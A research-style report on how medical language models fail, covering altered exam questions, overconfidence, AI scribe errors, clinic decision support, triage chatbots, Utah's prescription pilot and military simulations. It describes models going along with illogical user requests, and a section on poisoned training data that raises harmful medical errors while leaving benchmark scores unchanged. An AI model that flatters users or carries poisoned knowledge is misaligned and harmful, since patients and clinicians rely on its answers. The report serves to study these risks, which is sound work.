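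1. A familiar cue appears next to a fact that rules out the usual answer. In one question the patient takes a blood thinner, which medical texts often link with bleeding in the brain, but he has no brain.
2. The usual diagnosis or treatment is plausible but the question doesn't give enough information to justify it. The right choice is to seek more information, an option in 53 of the 100 questions.
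3. A measurement falls near a familiar cut-off, but the context makes the cut-off irrelevant. For instance, an oxygen saturation of 88% would be alarming at sea level but can be normal for someone who lives at 4,000 metres. (This example is invented.)

The researchers kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought it reasonable for a medical graduate, so that wrong answers would reflect inflexible reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

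Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models tested were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both 50%), and o1 (48%). Three open models tuned on medical text scored close to zero. Some errors were strange. On a question about measuring blood pressure in a patient with an amputated limb, o1 claimed that special cuffs can measure it on the forehead. GPT-4o suspected a brain bleed in the patient without a brain because his brain-wave recording was abnormal.

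Kim and colleagues measured confidence by putting each question to each model 15 times, varying the patient's age by up to ten days, and checking how much the answers agreed. The four best models were overconfident, and the smaller ones more so. Overconfidence worsens a model's Brier score. A model that gives the same answer all 15 times to every question but is right on only half of them would score 0.5, whereas one with the same accuracy and 50% confidence would score 0.25. The models' Brier scores were much worse than on ordinary clinical questions, but this partly reflects lower accuracy, so comparing confidence with accuracy directly gives better evidence of overconfidence.

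The gap between physicians and models is less certain than the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy. With only five physicians, the standard error of their average is 5.3 points, so their true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 76%. Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine and consistently wrong on eight. Kim and colleagues argue that the questions are probably sound because flawed ones would have produced inconsistent answers. But if the answer key were wrong, a good model would consistently give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Their manual check of the eight questions that both the physicians and the model missed is better evidence, and it found no systematic flaws.

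In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same questions as part of a suite of 30 medical benchmarks. The models averaged 37%, the second-lowest score among the benchmarks the researchers could score automatically. This suggests that the questions are still hard for most models. It doesn't show whether the best models now match physicians, because the average includes very small open models as well as commercial ones such as GPT-5.2. Future gains will also be harder to interpret because the questions are public and developers may have trained on them.

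### Removing the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions in the style of US licensing exams and replaced the right option with "none of the other answers". A clinician checked each altered question, leaving 68 in which the new option was clearly correct. Six models answered both versions of these questions, reasoning step by step.

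| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85–93% | 49–62% | 26–37 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

This report's table groups three models because the paper's text and table disagree about how much each one's score fell. The paper's confidence intervals also fit a set of 74 questions, not 68. These discrepancies make the details somewhat uncertain, but they are too small to explain drops of 26 points or more.

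The option "None of these" doesn't seem to confuse models merely by being present. *LANTERN* (2026), which used general benchmarks, found that accuracy rose slightly for most models on most benchmarks when the phrase replaced a wrong option, but fell substantially for every model when it replaced the right one. Still, Bedi and colleagues did not test doctors on the altered questions. Doctors might also find it harder to reject every option than to recognise the right one, which would explain part of the fall.

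A newer model had the same weakness. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, including the chat version of GPT-5.2, with the same substitution. They used exam questions and cases from the *JAMA* journals' Clinical Challenges, which describe real patients and ask what the doctor should do next. With three wrong options and "None of the Above", GPT-5.2 chose correctly in about 50% of these cases and GPT-4o in about 30%, where guessing would give 25%. Several smaller models did worse than guessing. (The paper's discussion says that GPT-5.2 rejected the wrong options least often of all the models, which contradicts these results.) When "None of the Above" was reworded as "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose it only 25% of the time, and when it was reworded as "I need assistance", 20%.

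Some of the GPT-5.2 answers marked wrong may be defensible. Guo, Yan and colleagues do not describe checking their cases for a second defensible answer, a check that removed 32 of Bedi's 100 questions. If 32% of their cases also had one, and GPT-5.2 chose it each time, its success rate on the valid cases would be 50/68, or about 74%, rather than 50%. It would still choose a wrong option in about one valid case out of four.

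It is unclear whether longer reasoning helps. The two models in Bedi's study that reason at length before answering lost the least accuracy. But in *CLEAR*, a prompt to reason step by step raised the average rate of choosing "None of the Above" by only 2.4 points on the *JAMA* cases. Warner and colleagues found that giving OpenAI's open models more reasoning effort improved their scores on all but two benchmarks, one of which was a medical "none of the above" test. Neither Bedi's study nor *CLEAR* measured the models' confidence, so neither shows whether a confidence threshold would have caught these errors.

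### The order of the options, and missing images

Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question should not change the answer, but in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) it changed 59.1% of a medical model's answers on MedMCQA. Stronger models are less sensitive. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) reports that in stress tests by Gu and colleagues, such changes lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on medical text questions by 4% to 6%.

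Warner and colleagues used the mARC-QA questions to compare the effect of order with that of ordinary randomness. They ran each model several times and took the difference between its highest and lowest scores.

| Model | Spread with shuffled options | Spread with the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 11 points | 2 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 points | 2 points |

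With 100 questions, the differences for GPT-5.1 and Claude are only two or three answers. Grok 4 was clearly affected by order, although it ranked third on the automatically scored benchmarks. The weakness has therefore shrunk in most leading models, but a model with a high overall score can still have it.

Questions with images allow a more informative alteration. If a question depends on a chest X-ray, removing the X-ray should reduce accuracy to about the level of guessing, and replacing it with another patient's should change the answer. A model that does almost as well without the image must be using the text. For example, a question that mentions a 70-year-old smoker with weight loss strongly hints at lung cancer. Such a model might score well on the benchmark and still miss the cancer in a young non-smoker. Neither accuracy with the images in place nor shuffling the options can reveal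 this. A hospital can easily run the check on its own cases with a blank image, and should record the model's confidence at the same time. If the model is just as confident without the scan, its confidence score doesn't reflect what the scan shows.

### Typing errors, tone and formatting

Patients' messages vary in ways unrelated to their illness. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered 61 cancer-patient questions written by GPT-4 and 147 real health questions from Reddit. They made nine changes to each question, such as adding typing errors or extra spaces, making the tone more dramatic, and swapping the patient's gender where it had no medical relevance. Four models (GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med) then advised whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or other resource.

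The table gives results for the question about managing at home. Each figure is the number of percentage points above the result of rerunning the unaltered message, averaged over the models.

| Alteration | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
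| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (could be chance) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Gourabathina and colleagues report that overall accuracy on these messages did not change, although the models told more patients who needed care to stay at home. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would have missed this shift towards more dangerous errors.

In a second test, the models diagnosed 1,333 cases, mostly from exam questions, and some of the tests simulated a conversation with the patient. Accuracy fell by about 7 points on average. The drop was similar, between 5 and 9 points, for changes as different as swapping the patient's gender and putting the text in capitals. Part of the drop may therefore come from something the altered versions shared, such as how the researchers processed them. The main test also relied on Llama-3-8B to rewrite the tone and gender of the messages and to classify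 the models' advice. The researchers checked Llama's output by hand but plan to use human writers and annotators in future.

Tests of newer models give mixed results. GPT-5.5's average accuracy barely changed when testers added irrelevant text, but *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 points in its thinking mode, the largest loss among the leading systems tested. Accuracy fell most on school mathematics and least on yes-or-no questions. The samples were small, with 100 questions each, and neither study used medical questions. The nearest medical evidence is from *GAPS* (2025), in which language noise lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores moderately, and most on questions that required inference from uncertain evidence. None of these studies measured whether models wrongly told patients to stay at home, which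 is where the older models did worst.

### Other patients and other languages

In the study by Gourabathina and colleagues, after most alterations, the models wrongly advised women more often than men against seeing a clinician, even when gender was medically irrelevant. The differences persisted when the researchers removed all mention of gender and grouped patients by the gender that each model guessed. Deleting gender from a patient's record is therefore not enough to remove the effect.

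A bias like this can distort a model's confidence as well as its accuracy, as *Calibrated?* found when questions mentioned a patient's sexual orientation or religion. Clinicians have biases too, so a complete test would compare models with them. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) was designed to do this, and changes gender, style and format to see whether models' treatment decisions shift in the same way as clinicians'. It also warns that some formats may hide or play down clinical information, in which case a change in the answer may be justified.

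The effect of language is harder to isolate. A translated question should have the same answer as the original, but a licensing exam from another country also differs in its diseases, drugs and guidelines. Bentegeac and colleagues found poor discrimination in small models on the exam used in mainland China, but this can't be attributed to language alone. Gourabathina and colleagues used typing errors and extra spaces to simulate messages from patients with limited English. Such patients may also leave out symptoms or choose a misleading word, so their test probably understates the problem.

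### False statements in the prompt

A user may state something false, such as an earlier doctor's wrong diagnosis. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy on exam questions fell when the prompt presented a wrong opinion assertively. It recommends that users phrase opinions tentatively and supply the full history, examination findings and test results.

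Some of that fall may be reasonable, because a colleague's opinion is evidence. Suppose a model gives pneumonia a 70% probability and heart failure 30%, and a doctor who is right 80% of the time in such cases says it is heart failure. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heart failure should rise to

$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2}\approx 63\%$$

The model should change its answer, but the test will count the change as an error if the patient has pneumonia. A fair test would check whether the model's confidence changes by about the right amount. A model does have a fault if it drops its answer because of a confident tone, with no new evidence.

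An early version of *When Helpfulness Backfires*, later published by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), tested models on drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. The models often complied with requests that made no sense, even when they had the knowledge to recognise the flaw. One such request might ask for a leaflet telling patients to switch from Tylenol to acetaminophen because the latter is safer, though they are the same drug. The paper recommends tuning models to reject such requests while still answering sensible ones.

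Guo, Yan and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback causes both this and the reluctance to choose "None of the Above", because it rewards models for going along with the user. They did not test this explanation. The false-premise results come from models of GPT-4o's generation or near it, and the fault may depend on how a developer tunes a model, so a hospital should test each new version for it.

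### Poisoned training data

The alterations so far are all made to the prompt, but false information can also enter a model through its training text. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated this with The Pile, a public collection of text that developers use for training. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the models more likely to produce harmful medical errors. The poisoned models still scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

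The benchmarks probably missed the damage because the false information concerned particular topics, while the questions are spread across all of medicine. Semantic entropy would also be a weak safeguard because it misses errors that a model repeats every time. Alber and colleagues instead propose checking the model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and other entities. This check doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but it covers only relationships that are in the database.

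Souly, Rando and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stays about the same as the training data grow. Their work concerns language models in general, so it doesn't show that the medical result holds for the models of 2026, but it gives no reason to expect that size alone protects them. Abtahi and colleagues (2026) estimate that poisoning of health-care AI would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, based on an analysis of possible scenarios rather than real incidents.

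### Do altered exam questions matter in practice?

Kim and colleagues accept that doctors are unlikely to meet their questions in practice. The questions offer four answer options and include cases as rare as a patient with no brain. The aim was to find ways in which models fail, so a score of 52% on mARC-QA does not estimate how often a model would be wrong about real patients.

Several of the alterations, though, are more realistic than the original questions. Patients make typing errors and write in capitals, and the right diagnosis is often missing from a doctor's first list. *Beyond MedQA* (2025) points out that an exam question supplies the history and test results that a doctor would have to obtain by asking questions and ordering the right tests, which probably makes models look better than they would be in a consultation. In *GAPS*, GPT-5 scored 0.72 on factual recall but 0.45 when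 the evidence was sparse or conflicting. In *CLEAR*, models rejected wrong options less often on the real *JAMA* cases than on the exam questions.

The objection has more force against using the size of a fall to predict harm. Bedi and colleagues did not test models that could look up documents or had been tuned for the task, as a hospital's system might be. The harm also depends on how often such cases occur. Suppose a model is right on 90% of ordinary questions and 50% of questions with a misleading cue, and 5% of a clinic's questions have such a cue. Its overall error rate is

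$$0.95\times0.10+0.05\times0.50=12\%$$

This is only two points higher than without the misleading cues, and a clinic might not notice the difference. But if the model is as confident on the questions with misleading cues as on the others, a confidence threshold won't separate them, and half of the answers to them will be wrong. The clinic can estimate how common these questions are and how often the model gets them wrong by having a clinician review a few hundred of its past questions, count those with a misleading cue and write altered versions of the rest. Physicians should also answer a sample of the altered questions, so that the clinic can tell which ones are simply hard.

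## Errors and safeguards in clinical use

Tests with altered exam questions show how a model can fail, while studies in clinics measure how often its failures reach a patient's record or treatment and how often someone catches them first. Most published studies of medical products report error rates but give little information on whether the product estimated its uncertainty, whether anyone acted on that estimate, or whether the estimate was checked again after the patients or model changed.

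### Invented sentences in transcripts

A tool that drafts notes from a consultation first turns speech into text, and mistakes at that stage can carry over into the note. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on 13,140 short recordings of interviews, about 40% of them with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran the recordings through Whisper in April and May 2023 and looked for extra text that differed between the two runs. They then checked manually and confirmed invented text in the transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%.

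One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's first transcript added a mixing bowl and softened butter, and its second added egg wash. Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the invented passages as harmful, for example because they described violence or falsely said someone had a medical condition. Invented passages were more common in recordings with long silences, which are typical of aphasia.

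Like semantic entropy, this search misses invented text that recurs every time, so 1.4% may be too low. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) describes earlier evidence that the text Whisper invents for recordings without speech is systematic. It cites a 2025 experiment by Barański and colleagues in which a later version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of such recordings, often stock phrases like those in subtitles. A scribe could prevent many of these errors by using a separate program to check whether anyone is speaking.

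### Errors in drafted notes

An ambient scribe records a visit and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician edits and signs. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* cites an estimate that a third of US providers have access to one. Published error rates for drafted notes are hard to compare because researchers count errors differently.

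For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from 18 versions of a note-writing system. The preprint lists Tortus AI, a London company that makes an AI scribe, as an affiliation for everyone on the paper, so these are a vendor's figures. Two other studies come from a university and a health system. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven commercial scribes on recordings of eight acted consultations. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a live pilot at the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts.

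| Study | What counts as an error | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | A clinician's judgement of each sentence | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Taylor and colleagues | The treating physician's judgement of the whole note | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes |
| Draper and colleagues | Any difference in clinical content from a checked transcript | Median of 0 to 1 per consultation, depending on the product | Median of 1 to 6 per consultation |

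The vendor's rate looks much lower than the one from Davis, but it applies to sentences. If a note has 20 sentences and errors fall independently, the chance that it contains at least one hallucination is

$$1-(1-0.0147)^{20}\approx 26\%$$

The physicians at Davis may also have missed some errors because they rated their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later. Reported omissions differ partly because Draper and colleagues counted any clinical detail missing from the note, whereas Taylor and colleagues counted only what the physician would have written down.

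Asgari and colleagues also report that better prompts and workflows brought major errors below the rates previously reported for human note-takers, but those earlier publications may have counted errors differently.

In Draper's study, hallucinations were rarer than omissions but more often severe. Four doctors rated the errors and placed 18.8% of the hallucinations in the two highest severity levels, compared with 5.3% of the omissions. Because omissions made up 84% of all errors, they still accounted for 60% of the severe ones. Checking only for hallucinations would therefore miss most of the severe errors.

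At Davis, 68% of the rated drafts had no faults, and 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft contained an incorrect instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, and another left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. The vendor's software tracked editing in 960 notes, and physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 of the notes (14.9%) untouched.

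If the untouched notes were as likely as the others to contain a serious error, about 60 of the 7,545 notes (14.9% × 5.3%) would have entered patients' records with one. The true number could be lower if physicians left notes alone because they were good, or higher if physicians missed serious errors in the notes they edited.

Scribes seem to do worst when the clinician is unsure. In Draper's study, the median number of errors was zero for the headache consultation, where the clinician gave a clear diagnosis, and five for the rash consultation, where the diagnosis was uncertain and required further tests. Draper and colleagues offer the uncertainty only as a possible explanation, but it fits the finding in *Possible or Definite?* that models tend to turn hedged statements into definite ones. In the prostate consultation, four of the seven scribes added a diagnosis that the clinician had not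 proposed.

SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a similar error from an August 2026 preprint by Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one test scenario, the clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint, then changed to a wrist brace, but the note recorded the splint as applied.

An AI scribe could mark such passages as doubtful, but neither Draper's study nor the Davis pilot describes one that did, so the clinician has to check every sentence.

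According to HealthDay's *ACP* (2026), Reddy and colleagues had 11 AI scribes and 18 people write notes from recordings of five standard primary care cases. Raters who didn't know the source scored the human notes higher in all five cases. The largest gap was for acute low back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. Doctors who have to write while seeing patients might do less well than people working from a recording. TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, which appears to cover the same study, adds that the AI scribes were less consistent than clinicians when the recordings included background noise, face masks or non-native speakers.

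In *AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians*, a survey of 16 physicians, one reported problems with noise, older patients and gestures such as nodding. Another wrote that most emergency patients can't give a clear history, so the AI's drafts took a long time to edit.

Few researchers have checked whether a summariser's error rate holds at other institutions or in other populations. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, of which only two tested the system on such data and only one analysed risks to patients. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking how many notes physicians leave unedited, because a rise could mean that they have become less careful. Their rating form took a median of 38 seconds per note, so a hospital could feasibly repeat the survey after each software update.

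### Time and burnout

AI scribes mainly benefit clinicians. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) reports a two-month trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to their usual practice. Physicians using Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group. For Microsoft's DAX the difference was 1.7%, which could be chance. Burnout and workload scores improved modestly with both products, though the researchers want larger trials to confirm this.

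The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits. They reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* describes the inaccuracies as mostly omissions and wrong pronouns. The reports of inaccuracies come from a survey of physicians' impressions, so they don't give an error rate.

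A second randomised trial gave 66 clinicians an AI scribe in three waves and found a clinically meaningful fall in burnout scores (UW Health, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*). *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* (Consultant360), which seems to cover the same trial, reports about 22 minutes less documentation per day, no loss of note quality and more accurate billing codes.

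Studies without random assignment also find benefits, but less consistently:

- TechTarget's *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience* describes a comparison of 1,809 clinicians who had a scribe with 6,772 who did not, across five US health systems. Those with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation and saw half a patient more per week.
- In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The study had no control group.
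- *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* measured a saving of 13.6 minutes a day, or about an hour over a five-day week, although most of the physicians reported saving hours per week. Burnout symptoms did not change significantly.

Reviews that pool such studies disagree about the size of the effect. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a review that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload (0.71 standard deviations), but the studies it pooled varied widely and were generally of low quality. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reports a reduction in documentation time of 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval that includes zero, and notes that two products, Abridge and DAX, dominate the evidence.

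When a scribe saves little time, more careful checking can use up the savings. A doctor who saves 16 minutes over 20 visits would lose all of that time by spending an extra 48 seconds on each note. She might still prefer the scribe, because the trials suggest that it makes work less tiring even when it saves little time.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check its clinicians' decisions. The tool, AI Consult, runs in the background as the clinician fills in the electronic patient record. It shows green if it finds no problems, yellow for advice the clinician can choose to open, and red for a safety-critical problem the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician makes the final decision.

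*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 20,589 visits to clinicians who had the tool with 18,990 visits to clinicians who did not. Penda randomly assigned clinicians to the two groups within each clinic. Without knowing which group each visit belonged to, 108 physicians checked a random sample of the records for clinically meaningful errors. The table shows results for the main study period. The error rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published reductions.

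| Type of error | Visits with an error, no tool | Visits with an error, AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

One treatment error was avoided for about every 14 visits. This is a substantial benefit, even though about half of the visits still had a treatment error by the panel's standard.

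GPT-4o chose the colour using definitions and examples in the prompt, and the tool did not display a probability. Penda defined red as a high probability or a high severity of harm, so a clinician couldn't tell from a red alert which one applied. Korom and colleagues checked how well the colours matched the panel's judgement, which few studies of medical products do. The table gives the share of visits with an error for each final colour, including visits where the clinician did not see the colour.

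| Type of error | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests ordered | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours separated good decisions from bad ones in three of the four categories but were useless for tests. The panel also found errors in a fifth of the diagnoses and a third of the treatments marked green. A clinician prone to automation bias could take the green tick as proof that the decision was right.

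Clinicians ignored many of the alerts at first. In the opening weeks, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then made the software faster, appointed "peer champions" to coach colleagues, and told each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved compared with others. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool in the first month, which could be chance, and 12.7% lower afterwards. Clinicians also learned from the tool, and the share of their visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%.

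OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians on the panel. Panel members who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The panel saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement, particularly in history-taking, may reflect better documentation rather than better care.

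Visits took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0, and patients did not clearly fare better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for this follow-up. A study would need far more patients to detect a difference that small.

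Korom and colleagues found no case in Penda's safety reports in which the tool's advice caused harm. But there were only 12 reports during the study, and staff can report only what they notice. The separate review of Kenyan clinic records mentioned earlier found harmful advice in about one record in 13, so reading a sample of records is evidently a more sensitive check.

Two patients in the safety reports died, and in both cases the tool had raised red alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the group without access to the tool. The other was an infant with low oxygen, seen in the first weeks, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen. Nobody knows whether the infant's clinician saw them.

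The results apply to GPT-4o in a network that had spent years working on its digital records. Penda designed the tool to allow other models, but the paper doesn't report repeating the comparison with one. A new model might show red alerts more or less often under the same prompt, so Penda would have to check the colours against physicians' judgement again. A clinic elsewhere would need its own thresholds. Penda had to make its red alerts for incomplete histories more lenient because they required more detail than its clinicians could realistically record.

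### Chatbots and the public

Members of the public have no colleague to check the advice they get from a chatbot, and they may not know which facts to mention. Bean and colleagues studied this problem in a randomised study of 1,298 people in the United Kingdom, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). Each participant read medical scenarios, named a condition that could explain the symptoms and decided what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

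| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

In one study, people using a chatbot did no better than the control group, partly because they left out important details and did not always follow the model's correct suggestions. A confidence score for the model's answer would not have fixed this. High confidence can be justified given the symptoms reported, but the advice can still be bad if the user forgot to mention the crucial one. The models in the study are now old, but newer ones also depend on what users tell them.

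OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues used cases written by clinicians to test its advice on how urgently to seek care. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two. The cases supplied the relevant facts, so the test leaves out the errors that Bean and colleagues observed when real people described the symptoms.

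### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company as long as it follows a contract that includes safety and privacy protections. The pilot includes 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

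The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows Doctronic's AI to renew a licensed provider's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) adds that the system passes uncertain cases to clinicians, a form of abstention. The state's page doesn't explain how the system decides that a case is uncertain or how many cases it passed on for that reason.

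When the state published its update after about three months, the pilot was still in its first phase. A licensed practitioner had to authorise every request, so the system had not yet acted alone. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

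Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the system had acted alone, it would have renewed six or seven of every 100 requests against a physician's judgement. Doctronic sorted the disagreements in its earlier reports into categories from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

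Agreement is weak evidence of safety here because the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and automation bias could have made them more likely to agree with a recommendation. The state has begun an independent review. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Doctronic reported that, before the pilot, its system reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five urgent-care cases and a compatible treatment plan in 99%. Those cases tested diagnosis and treatment choices, not whether a patient should stay on an existing drug.

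Physicians will review the output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. That is a small sample for catching rare errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 250 independent cases is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which stays above 5% for any *p* below about 1.2%. Finding no serious errors would therefore still be compatible with up to about 12 per 1,000 renewals. The programme covers 192 drugs, so the sample averages little more than one patient per drug and can't show whether the system handles some drugs much worse than others.

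The office says it does not yet have robust evidence of benefit because most measures of benefit belong to later phases. It has heard informally that people value the round-the-clock service and choice of languages, and some pharmacists find the system convenient. The state's medical licensing board wrote to the office about the pilot in April, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Clinicians in charge of licensing say the programme blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026).

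In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also considers whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records, weighing the advantages of access against the information that US clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. Access would also affect which cases the system can recognise as uncertain. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney problem, a system without the record has no reason to refer her to a doctor.

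## Military models in simulations and in use

Penda Health was able to ask 108 physicians to review the patient visits its tool advised on. Armed forces have published little comparable evidence about the language models they use. The public evidence comes mainly from researchers' simulations with commercial models and from press reports that rely largely on unnamed sources.

### Asking for the same advice twenty times

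*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested whether a model gives the same military advice when asked the same question again. The war game is a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. Five models of the time had to recommend a course of action to the president in their own words. Earlier studies had offered a fixed list of moves, which makes answers easy to compare but limits the advice a model can give.

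The researchers scored inconsistency in three steps:

1. Put the question to the model 20 times at a temperature of 1, the default setting.
2. Compare each of the 190 possible pairs of answers with BERTScore. This program turns every token into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, matches it with the most similar token in the other text, and combines the matches into a similarity *B* between about 0 and 1.
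3. Subtract each similarity from one and take the average:

$$I=\frac{1}{190}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-B(a_i,a_j)\bigr)$$

To interpret the scores, the researchers had GPT-4o mini answer general questions and then alter its answers. The average score was 0.08 when it swapped in synonyms, 0.17 when it reordered the text, and 0.37 when it changed the meaning but kept the wording as close as possible. The researchers treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning.

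All five models' answers were far more inconsistent than rewording alone would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. A second experiment simulated an American ship misfiring and causing Chinese casualties, after which China either called for calm or demanded more control over the territory. The models' answers then varied somewhat less, whichever way China reacted. Hiding the countries' names did not remove the inconsistency.

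Averaging the differences between pairs of answers can still hide the answer that matters most. Suppose 19 of 20 answers recommend talks and one recommends a strike. If the 19 differ from one another by 0.10 and from the strike by 0.60, the score is (171 × 0.10 + 19 × 0.60)/190, or 0.15. That is well under the threshold, even though following one of the 20 answers would start a war.

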